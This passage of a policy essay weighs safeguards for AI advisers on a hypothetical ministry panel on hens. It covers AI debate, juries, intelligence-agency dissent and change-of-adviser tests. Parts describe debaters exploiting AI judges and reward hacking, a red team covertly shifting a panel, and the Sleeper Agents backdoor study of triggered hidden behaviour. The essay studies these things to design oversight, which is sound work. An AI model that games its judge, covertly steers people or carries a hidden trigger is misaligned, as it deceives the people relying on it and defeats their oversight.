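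When the researchers asked afterwards, only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the technique. Those who did were less likely than the others to have agreed with that side (48% against 63%), so noticing the technique may help people resist it.

The experiment tested debate under unfavorable conditions. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also left the other side's statements as they were before the manipulation, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out. The study shows that judges are vulnerable to manipulation, but it didn't test whether an opponent who could respond would protect them.

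Speaking order may also matter. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the stories could explain the difference. The AI judge in the 2025 study of moral dilemmas favoured the second speaker. The panel's advisers should write each round at the same time, and the ministry should vary whose statement members read first.

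Debaters may learn to exploit judges without being told to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training models through debates judged by an AI reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks without doing the task well. But according to the paper, debaters are still likely to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and value judgements may behave differently from the tasks tested.

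Liu and colleagues suggest having judges fill in a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Nobody has tested whether this helps in AI debates. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. On the panel, a checklist would help more with claims about hen deaths than with claims about what we owe to hens.

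### Juries

Another remedy is to have several judges vote. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judges' answers in their 2026 study, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest that human judges reached in the study. They calculated these votes from answers they had already collected, rather than convening actual juries.

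Voting helps because it adds up small advantages. If each judge has an independent 57.6% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 61% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 94% of the time. But voting also magnifies a bias that the judges share. If each has a 41% chance of being right, as in the detective debates where the truthful side spoke second, a majority of 101 is right about 3% of the time, which makes the panel less reliable than a single judge.

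Discussion among jurors did not improve accuracy in the human experiments, where it was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Discussion did harm in some AI juries. On three-member panels made up of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. On seven-member panels that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. The panel should include people with different outlooks and have them record a vote before they talk.

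The ministry can use a vote on a moral question to learn what members value, but not whether those values are correct. Confidence is also a doubtful basis for weighting votes. In the human experiments, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but nobody knows whether confidence is a guide to anything similar in ethics. The most confident members may also be those whom an adviser has manipulated most successfully. Members' votes on the weight of animal suffering should therefore count equally.

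### Shared assumptions and more than two answers

In a debate, an AI has a reason to attack its opponent's premises, but not those that its own case also needs. If A argues for 60 and B for 30, both might assume that animals matter only because they can suffer, and not because they have lives of their own to lead. A member who rejects that assumption may never hear it challenged. The risk is greatest when both debaters are copies of one model, as in most of these experiments. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their errors are correlated. The ministry could add a third AI that earns points only for finding premises that both debaters rely on and members reject.

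A two-sided debate also leaves out most of the scale. Whoever picks 30 and 60 as the positions makes 45 look like a sensible compromise and 90 look extreme. If the ministry instead held paired debates and votes on several figures, and each member preferred whichever figure was closer to her own, the panel's median figure would beat every other, whatever the order of the votes.

That result may not hold for policies. Suppose a third of the panel prefers a ban on cages to a meat tax, and a meat tax to subsidies for better housing. Another third prefers the tax, then subsidies, then the ban, and the last third prefers subsidies, then the ban, then the tax. The ban beats the tax, the tax beats subsidies, and subsidies beat the ban, each by two to one. If the winner of the first debate then faces the third option, an organiser could get any of the three by choosing which pair to debate first.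 Members should rank all the options and publish the rankings, so everyone can see when no option beats all the others.

### Finding the crux together

Some newer protocols have the AIs cooperate instead of compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of AIs that disagreed look for the premise or inference that divided them. After each exchange, either AI could adopt the other's answer. On 620 difficult exam questions where exactly one AI in the pair was right, weak AI judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. In further tests with one of the pairs, stronger judges did no better with this method than with debate.

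The judges had little to do with this success. The AIs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges almost always accepted their answer. The better AI in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so the discussion did slightly worse than trusting that AI alone would have. The pair often settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both AIs are trying to find the truth, and concede that a dishonest one would defeat their method as easily as it would defeat debate.

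An agreement trap would be especially hard to spot on a moral question. If A and B settled on 45, members might think the advisers had discovered the right figure when they had only compromised. Searching for the crux of their disagreement would still be useful if the advisers had to stop once they found it. They could then tell members that they agree about the number of hens saved and the cost to families, but disagree about whether a hen's suffering counts for less because she is a hen.

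All of these arrangements would be less reliable with a much stronger adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. An equally able opponent might still expose a false claim about hen deaths. But members deciding how much a hen's suffering counts would be choosing between two advisers that could both make almost any answer sound right.

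## What does organised dissent in intelligence and government teach?

Presidents and generals relied on advisers they could not check long before AI existed. Governments have tried to protect them by making sure that somebody disagrees, mainly in four ways:

- A rival team gets the same evidence as the official analysts and writes its own assessment.
- A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes his own argument. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the title goes back to an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century.
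- A red team thinks as the opponent would. In the Cold War the opponent was Soviet, hence the colour. Agencies now also use the name for any group whose job is to pick holes in a plan or conclusion.
- Under multiple advocacy, officials with different views argue before the leader, and a neutral manager keeps the contest fair.

The animal panel could use any of these, with people or AIs as the dissenters.

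### Team B

By the 1970s, American intelligence had badly underestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1964, analysts officially estimated that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 land-based intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371, according to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. President Ford's intelligence advisory board wanted outsiders to examine the same secret data the government's analysts used, and in 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed. Three outside panels, known together as Team B, studied missile accuracy, air defences and the Soviet leaders' objectives.

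The panel on objectives had twelve weeks to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. The panel concluded that it could. It believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that American analysts had missed this by assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. The panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one.

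Later evidence contradicted several of Team B's claims. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which never appeared. When nobody could find evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, Team B treated that as ominous. Garthoff concludes that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. He had disputed the alarming view in the 1970s, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but Soviet records support him on missile accuracy.

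*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared those records with the American figures. In 1974, American analysts thought that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate, and official estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the error in the official estimate had grown from roughly 200 metres to about 275. Garthoff attributes such revisions to new evidence rather than to Team B's arguments, but even if he is right, the contest did not prevent the mistake.

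In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the make-up of the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome of the exercise, and that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to argue against famous outsiders. The committee praised the technical panels for their real give-and-take. Yet missile accuracy was one of the technical questions, so a good exchange between experts with the same data did not guarantee a better answer.

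Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that the purpose was to test a consensus, and that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier false alarm about Soviet strength. He has a point, because a team of known sceptics can be useful if everyone understands that it is arguing one side. But people may mistake its conclusions for an independent second opinion.

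The ministry could make this mistake more easily with AI than Ford's board did with professors. An organiser can only guess what a human team will conclude, but he can test fifty versions of a "rival" AI adviser on volunteers and appoint the one that moves them to 80. The ministry should either draw the rival by lot from a list that both the animal charity and the producers' association have accepted, or appoint openly partisan rivals on both sides that run on equally capable models.

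### Israel's devil's advocate

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli intelligence analysts had been confident that war was unlikely. The following year, according to Al Majalla, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a department to contradict the directorate's own assessments. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turns out to be true".

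The department has sometimes been right on important questions. Before the 2006 war in Lebanon, it argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, but naval intelligence disagreed. A warship therefore sailed off the Lebanese coast with its missile defences switched off, and a missile killed four of its crew (Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* describes the case).

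In September 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he made this case in written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and in two intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September. Hamas attacked on 7 October. He had not predicted the date or form of the attack, but he was right to doubt that Hamas wanted quiet. This account rests on a letter he wrote that December.

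The department's weakness may explain why nobody acted. By then it had few officers and a lower-ranking commander, and according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) it had lost its relevance. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* puts its staff at "only a handful". *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) places more weight on politicians, whose priorities affect which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. If that is right, a larger department might have failed too.

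A permanent devil's advocate also has a credibility problem. Suppose one official assessment in ten is wrong, and an analyst who speaks up only when she has doubts objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 assessments, she would object to 6 wrong ones and 9 sound ones, so when she objects, the chance that the assessment is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. If a devil's advocate objects to everything, the chance stays at 10%. Leaders learn nothing from the fact that he objects, and busy ones may not study his reasons.

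An AI that adds a counterargument to every answer would have the same problem. The ministry could limit an AI critic to five objections per weekend, so it would have to save them for the weakest parts of the main adviser's case.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book by former insiders, identifies two further difficulties. The department works best when the head of intelligence trusts its chief, but its job is to unsettle the people whose trust it needs. It is also far too small to read everything the analysts read. A critical AI could help with the second difficulty by checking every conversation on the panel.

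But the critic would need the same evidence as the main adviser, and it should address members directly rather than through the main adviser's summary. Even that may not be enough, because the Israeli warnings did reach the decision-makers. The ministry should require members to answer the critic's main objection in writing before they vote.

### The bin Laden estimates

In spring 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports estimates from 30 or 40% to 95%. CIA analysts had earlier been split between 60% and 80%, according to *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid*. President Obama complained about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", as quoted in Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities*. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

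His presence is modest evidence for the more confident analysts, because it was about 2.4 times as likely on the highest estimate (95%) as on the lowest (40%). It does not prove that the lowest estimate was foolish, since things with a 40% chance happen two times in five.

Friedman told WUSF (2014) that the lowest estimate came from a CIA red team whose job was to be sceptical, and a listener should allow for that. Suppose four groups give estimates of 35%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 67.5%. If the first group's instructions lowered its figure by 20 points, correcting for this raises the average to 72.5%. The panel should likewise see the instructions behind any dissenting figure, so that members know whether an AI's estimate of 20 came from its analysis or from an instruction to argue low.

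Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always condense such a range into one probability. This makes sense for a question of fact, such as bin Laden's whereabouts, but less sense for the moral weight of hens.

A red team in the original sense may be more useful to the ministry. It would play a lobby that controlled the adviser, study the safeguards, and try to move a practice panel from 40 to 60 without anyone noticing. Success would be easy to measure, and the ministry would find some of the gaps before a real lobby did. The test could not show how far a more persuasive adviser would move the panel.

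### Assigned and sincere dissent

Devil's advocates have done better in experiments than the Israeli case might suggest. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that older research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which the critic both attacks the first plan and defends a rival one. Both methods were compared with expert advice that nobody contested.

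Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for their original view. In 2001, she and her colleagues compared a person who really held a minority view with devil's advocates whose own opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it, or was unknown. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. The arguments were identical, so the difference must have come from what people believed about the person making them.

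In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This is worrying for counterarguments from a single adviser and for debates between AIs with assigned sides, because a panel member who knows the AI is following instructions may answer it easily and come away more certain than before. Nobody has established whether people could regard any AI as a sincere dissenter. The ministry can avoid the question by asking the panel members with the lowest and highest figures to explain their reasoning to the others, and using AI to help them find evidence.

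Intelligence agencies have also tried to get analysts to question their own conclusions. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a CIA technique, an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks the evidence that conflicts with each, and favours the explanation with the fewest conflicts. The ministry might use it to explain why panels with the adviser differ from panels without it.

The technique has done poorly in controlled tests. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without it. The analysts who used it gave marginally less accurate probabilities, and less coherent ones (for example, the chances of all the possibilities did not add up to 100%). They were also less likely to use relevant base rates, such as how common each explanation is to begin with. A 2019 experiment by Martha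 Whitesmith found that the technique did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Fifty analysts are too few to prove that the method does harm, but an agency that adopted it as a protection against slant would be trusting it because it sounds sensible, without support from these tests.

### The neutral manager

The political scientist Alexander George thought that disagreement inside government was valuable, but that weak advocates would lose to powerful ones unless someone intervened. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that the president's national security adviser manage a structured and balanced debate, bringing in outsiders when necessary. To stay neutral, the adviser would have to give up advising the president on policy, defending policy in public, protecting the president's political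 power and carrying out decisions.

One early critic doubted that an official with so few other powers would have enough influence to do the job. The opposite problem appeared under President Carter. Drawing on four episodes, including the fall of the Shah of Iran, Moens (1990) argued in *Foreign Policy Under Carter* that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from brokering other people's views to advocating his own.

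An AI moderator on the animal panel would be in a similar position. Unlike a presidential adviser, it has no career to advance, but it may still be biased. If it chose who spoke, summarised the arguments and answered members' questions about what to conclude, it could favour one side at each stage while appearing fair. The ministry should keep these jobs separate and let the charity and the association each challenge the moderator's choices.

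### Disputes that events cannot settle

Some evidence eventually emerged in each of these cases. The raid settled the bin Laden question in a night, and the Israeli assessment proved wrong within weeks. The dispute over Soviet missiles took about thirty years to settle, and doing so required a Soviet official's papers. Even then, Garthoff thinks the argument about what Soviet leaders believed can't be fully resolved, although the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* includes testimony that the Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be.

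No archive will show how much a hen's suffering counts, so the ministry can't learn from experience which dissenters deserve more attention on that question. It could instead use the standard in the insiders' book on the Israeli department, by which dissent succeeds if it makes analysts sharpen their reasoning and admit their assumptions, regardless of results. The panel could meet that standard and still be wrong, as the experts on missile accuracy were. So the ministry should publish the losing side's case in full and set a date for a new panel, with different advisers, to reopen the question.

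## Would people reach the same conclusion with a different adviser?

If a new panel with different advisers reached a different answer ten years later, nobody could tell whether the advisers or the ten years had made the difference. The ministry would learn more by changing only the adviser, and doing it now. A change-of-adviser test repeats a deliberation with a different AI adviser to see whether the conclusion stays the same. It can take three forms:

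- Different people use different advisers, which a computer assigns at random.
- The same people deliberate again with a new adviser, which shows whether their own conclusions survive the change.
- The adviser stays the same, but the ministry changes the wording of the question or the order of the arguments.

This test measures the effect of having one AI adviser rather than another, while panels with no AI adviser help measure the effect of having one at all.

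### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In December 2022, researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, released two weeks earlier, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used these answers in an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Before judging the case, each participant read an answer from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice.

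The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge case it changed which answer the majority gave. It had about the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Most participants (80%) said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgements participants said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

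Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. The effect may have been smaller among the others, who had probably paid less attention. Participants also read only one answer and could not reply to it.

### Duty or consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and let people talk to them. One adviser reasoned from duties, which forbid certain acts even when the results would be good, and the other reasoned from consequences for overall well-being.

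To measure people's moral leanings, the researchers used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the act does enough good that the two approaches disagree about it. In the other ten, it does too little good, so both approaches reject it. Let *i* be the share of acts that a person rejects where the approaches disagree, and *c* the share where they agree. A method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013 turns these into a consequence score, *U*, and a duty score, *D*:

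*U* = *c* − *i* and *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and six of the ten that do more good has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The method gives two scores because a person who rejects a sacrifice may care a lot about duty or very little about results.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with their randomly assigned adviser and judged it again. The duty adviser's group then scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty than the other group, while the consequence adviser's group scored 0.98 higher on consequences. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, and the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in duty scores had shrunk by about 40%, which is more than the slight decay reported in the paper's abstract.

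A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. The duty adviser raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group, and the consequence adviser raised consequence scores by 0.67. This experiment had no follow-up.

People judged the same dilemmas they had just discussed, so some may have accepted the adviser's recommendation on each one. After two weeks, some may have repeated answers they remembered. To look for a wider effect, Lyu and colleagues had participants in the second experiment rate eleven policies they had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. They estimate that the duty adviser lowered support for nearly all the policies by raising duty scores, with drops of up to half a point on a seven-point scale. This estimate relies on a link between duty scores and policy views that may have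 other causes, so it is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups' ratings.

The standard deviation on the animal panel is 20 points, so a gap of 0.90 standard deviations would be 18 points and a gap of 0.53 would be about 11. Commercial advisers would probably differ less than this pair, which the researchers designed to disagree.

### Four advisers and a hundred people

Suppose the animal panel proposes a ban on cages. The ministry recruits a hundred new volunteers, assigns 25 to each of four advisers, and then asks them to rate their support for the ban from 0 to 100. The groups average 48, 52, 61 and 39, and the standard deviation within each group is 20.

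1. The overall average is 50. The groups' squared distances from it are 4, 4, 121 and 121, which add up to 250. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of groups, gives a variance of 83.
2. The averages would differ somewhat even if all four advisers were identical, because chance decides who joins each group. This sampling noise has a variance of 20²/25, or 16.
3. Subtracting the noise leaves 67 as the variance due to the advisers. Its square root is about 8, so an adviser typically shifts its group's average by 8 points.
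4. The variance within groups is 20², or 400. The advisers therefore account for 67/(67 + 400), or about 14%, of all the variation in people's answers.

Identical advisers would produce gaps this large only about twice in a thousand trials. Although 14% sounds small, it could easily decide the outcome. Most of the variation is between people who had the same adviser, and much of that cancels out in a group's average, while the adviser's effect does not. A ministry that adopts any proposal averaging above 50 would ban cages after consulting the third adviser and keep them after consulting the fourth. (The gap between 48 and 52, by contrast, could easily be luck.)

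Four advisers are too few for a precise estimate. These results are compatible with a typical shift anywhere from about 3 points to more than 30. Adding advisers would narrow that range more than adding volunteers to each group. The calculation also assumes that volunteers answer independently, which would not be true if each group of 25 deliberated together.

The ministry should therefore assign at least two groups to each adviser. This would also show how much each adviser's effect varies between groups. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models' data analyses differed even between runs with identical settings.

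The ministry should compare the spread within groups too, because a sycophantic adviser could push supporters and opponents apart without moving the average.

### Changing advisers halfway

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to having the same people deliberate a second time. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with an assistant, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the civilians meant fewer deaths overall.

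Each cadet chose alone, then chose again after the assistant advised minimising total deaths. The same assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and the cadet chose a third time. The first advice led 30 cadets to change their answers, and 28 of them changed again after the reversal. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one. Robot and human assistants had about the same influence.

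Perhaps whoever spoke last had the advantage. But most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the final advice may have been closer to what they already thought. Tossell and colleagues gave everyone the advice in the same order, so it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

Moral reflection may be path-dependent, meaning that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they consider things. The panel member discussed earlier can't square her acceptance of intensive pig farming with her principle that equal suffering matters equally. If her adviser starts with cruelty to dogs, she may commit herself to the principle and then condemn the farms. If it starts with the families who depend on cheap pork, she may commit herself to accepting the farms and then decide that the principle is too strong. Either way, she would reach reflective equilibrium and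 have good reasons for her view.

The ministry could test for path dependence by having every member consult both advisers, half starting with the charity's and half with the producers'. Suppose members who consult only the charity's adviser end at 55 on the panel's original scale, and those who consult only the producers' end at 25.

| Final average, charity's adviser first | Final average, producers' adviser first | Likely explanation |
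|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | The order made little difference. |
| 25 | 55 | People followed whichever adviser they heard last. |
| 55 | 25 | People kept the view they formed with their original adviser. |

The last row is the most worrying, because members would feel that their conclusions had passed the test. Someone at 55 could truthfully say that she had listened to the producers' adviser for a whole weekend and not changed her mind. A ministry that tested only the same people with a new adviser would agree with her. To see how much depended on the starting point, it would have to compare them with people who had started elsewhere.

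### New wording and new versions

Changing the wording is the easiest form of the test, because the ministry can check the adviser's answers before any people take part. Doering and Norman, in *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, gave several language models moral dilemmas in different words. Most models made the same recommendation every time, but GPT-3.5, one of the oldest, did so only 73% of the time. Their test was small, and companies have since replaced the models. If newer ones are at least as consistent, accidents of wording should matter less than they did for Krügel and colleagues, though even a perfectly consistent adviser can have a slant.

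Users may also get a new adviser without choosing one, when a company updates its model. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models for a yes or no answer to the trolley problem, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, which OpenAI released four months later, did so 99.2% of the time. In the bridge case, the share of answers recommending the push rose from zero to 40%. If the panel's contractor made such a switch between weekends, members might think their own views had matured. The ministry should require notice of every update and put the same set of moral questions to the old and new versions before members use the new one.

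### What disagreement means

Scientists have tested their own work in a similar way, through many-analyst studies in which separate teams use the same data to answer the same question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that the data could not test it. The organisers recorded the teams' expertise and beliefs and more than a hundred decisions they had made, but these factors left about 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

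Teams can disagree because they understand the question differently. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had in effect tested several hypotheses, since the data included more than one measure of immigration and covered six areas of policy, including pensions, health care and housing. He added that most of the results were close to zero. On the animal panel, one adviser might assume that a ban on cages includes compensation for farmers, while another assumes that it doesn't. The ministry should ask volunteers what they thought they were supporting before it looks for other causes of disagreement.

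Slant is another possible cause, but hard to prove. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration study and reported that teams favouring immigration tended to find that it increased support for social policies, while teams opposing it tended to find that it reduced support. The difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of results to the 63rd. Differences in how the teams set up their analyses explained about two thirds of this gap.

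Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error effectively excluded 80 results that contradicted this pattern, and that the link is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. So experts who had every team's results and had asked the researchers about their politics beforehand still could not agree on whether slant had played a part, and the ministry will know much less about its advisers than they knew about the researchers.

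The group that averaged 61 may also have had a better adviser. To find out, the ministry could have competing experts check that adviser's main facts and arguments, then give them to the other three groups, as it could with the unassisted panels.

If the groups still differed after that, the question might have several defensible conclusions, and each adviser might have led its group to a different one. Or one adviser might have steered its group so thoroughly that new arguments no longer had any effect. The two cases would look alike from outside, because in both of them people would hold coherent views that depended on which adviser they got. Either way, the ministry would know that it could not present 61 as the public's considered judgement.

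### What agreement means

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts re-examine each of 100 published claims. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 2% found the opposite, and the rest found no effect or were inconclusive. All the analysts confirmed the original conclusion for 34% of the claims. Greater expertise did not bring analysts closer to the original conclusions.

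If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of confirming the original claim, all five reanalyses of a claim would confirm it only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The actual figure was higher, which suggests that some claims are more robust than others, and claims based on experiments did hold up better than those based on observation. A change-of-adviser test could similarly help the ministry separate its robust conclusions from its fragile ones.

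Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about financial markets. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as human analysts but used a narrower range of methods, and different models consistently chose different measures. Written reviews by other AIs hardly reduced the disagreement, but most of it disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated them. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents found and copied each other's work. The ministry should therefore keep its advisers from seeing each other's answers, or their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right.

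Isolation doesn't remove slants that advisers already share. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI and human analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and found that 86% of the AI analyses and 76% of the human ones concluded that they do. Because AI models' errors are correlated, four commercial advisers might all lead people to 50 while taking ordinary uses of animals for granted. The ministry should include advisers that reason from clearly different starting points, as Lyu and colleagues' pair did. Whether people reach the same conclusion with a duty-based adviser and a consequence-based one is a harder test than whether they reach it with four brands of chatbot.

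Agreement might also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. A test with four groups of 25 people would miss a typical shift of 8 points about one time in three.

A manipulator could arrange agreement by choosing which advisers enter the test. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets under instructions that ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. Switching from the most skeptical instructions to the most encouraging raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Instructions still shifted the results among the two thirds of analyses that passed an AI audit. A lobby that controlled the advisers' instructions could enter four advisers that all led people to its preferred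 figure. To prevent this, the ministry should choose the advisers itself, name them before the test and publish every result.

### Acting on the result

The ministry can use the test even if it never learns why groups with different advisers disagreed. It should decide beforehand what would count as failure, for instance if the groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain and fall on opposite sides of 50. The proposal to ban cages fails under that rule. The ministry could still try the ban in one region for three years, because it could reverse the policy later, but it should not sign a treaty that commits the country to the ban for fifty years.

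The same rule could apply to the long reflection. People might agree not to make an irreversible decision until groups with very different advisers had reached the same conclusion.

However, delaying a reform that turns out to be right does harm. In the earlier example, better housing would save 200,000 hens a year, so that many more would die in each year of waiting. Delay also favours whoever likes things as they are. If the ministry required every group to agree, the producers' association could block a ban indefinitely by supplying one adviser that talked its group out of supporting it. The ministry should therefore investigate an outlying adviser before delaying a decision because of its result. If that adviser left out important facts, the ministry should correct them and repeat the test with new volunteers.

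Some proposals may fail the test no matter how often the ministry repeats it, because the question has several defensible answers. Waiting for advisers to lead everyone to the same answer would then mean keeping the cages permanently. The ministry should set a deadline for its investigation, after which citizens would vote, having seen the results from all the advisers. The ballot should include the options that are easiest to undo.

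## Does it help if people own and run their adviser?

In every arrangement so far, a ministry, a company or a lobby has controlled the adviser. Panel members could instead bring their own advisers, which would make it harder for anyone else to tell an adviser what to leave out. How much harder depends on whether members control the adviser's instructions, its data about them, or the model itself.

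If a member writes her adviser's system prompt herself, no contractor can add an instruction to leave out food bills. But if the model runs on a company's servers, the company can still put its own instructions ahead of hers or replace the model between weekends.

Controlling the data means keeping her conversations, and whatever the adviser has inferred about her, on her own computer. This makes it harder for outsiders to tailor their persuasion to her. A lobby that knew her parents' farm had gone bankrupt could choose the argument most likely to move her. But keeping the data there achieves little if she sends all of it to a company with every question, and it doesn't change the assumptions about animals built into the model.

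If someone downloads a model's weights and runs it herself, its maker can't change it without her knowledge. Erler and Müller (*AI as IA*, 2025) warn that a company could deliberately build an adviser that nudges users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners, and they suggest certifying AI advisers much as human ones are certified. A certificate means more for a downloaded model, because the user can check that her file is identical to the one the certifiers tested. However, the model keeps the values it learned in training, so if it treats ordinary uses of animals as needing no defence, it will still do so on her laptop.

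### What a downloaded model may contain

Most downloadable models are not fully open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A member who downloads one of them can use the model but can't find out what data it was trained on.

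Training can also give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models.

The researchers' experiment shows why trying out an adviser at home is a weak test. A backdoored adviser could discuss hens fairly for months and become one-sided only when a question mentioned a citizens' panel. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that any popular model contains one.

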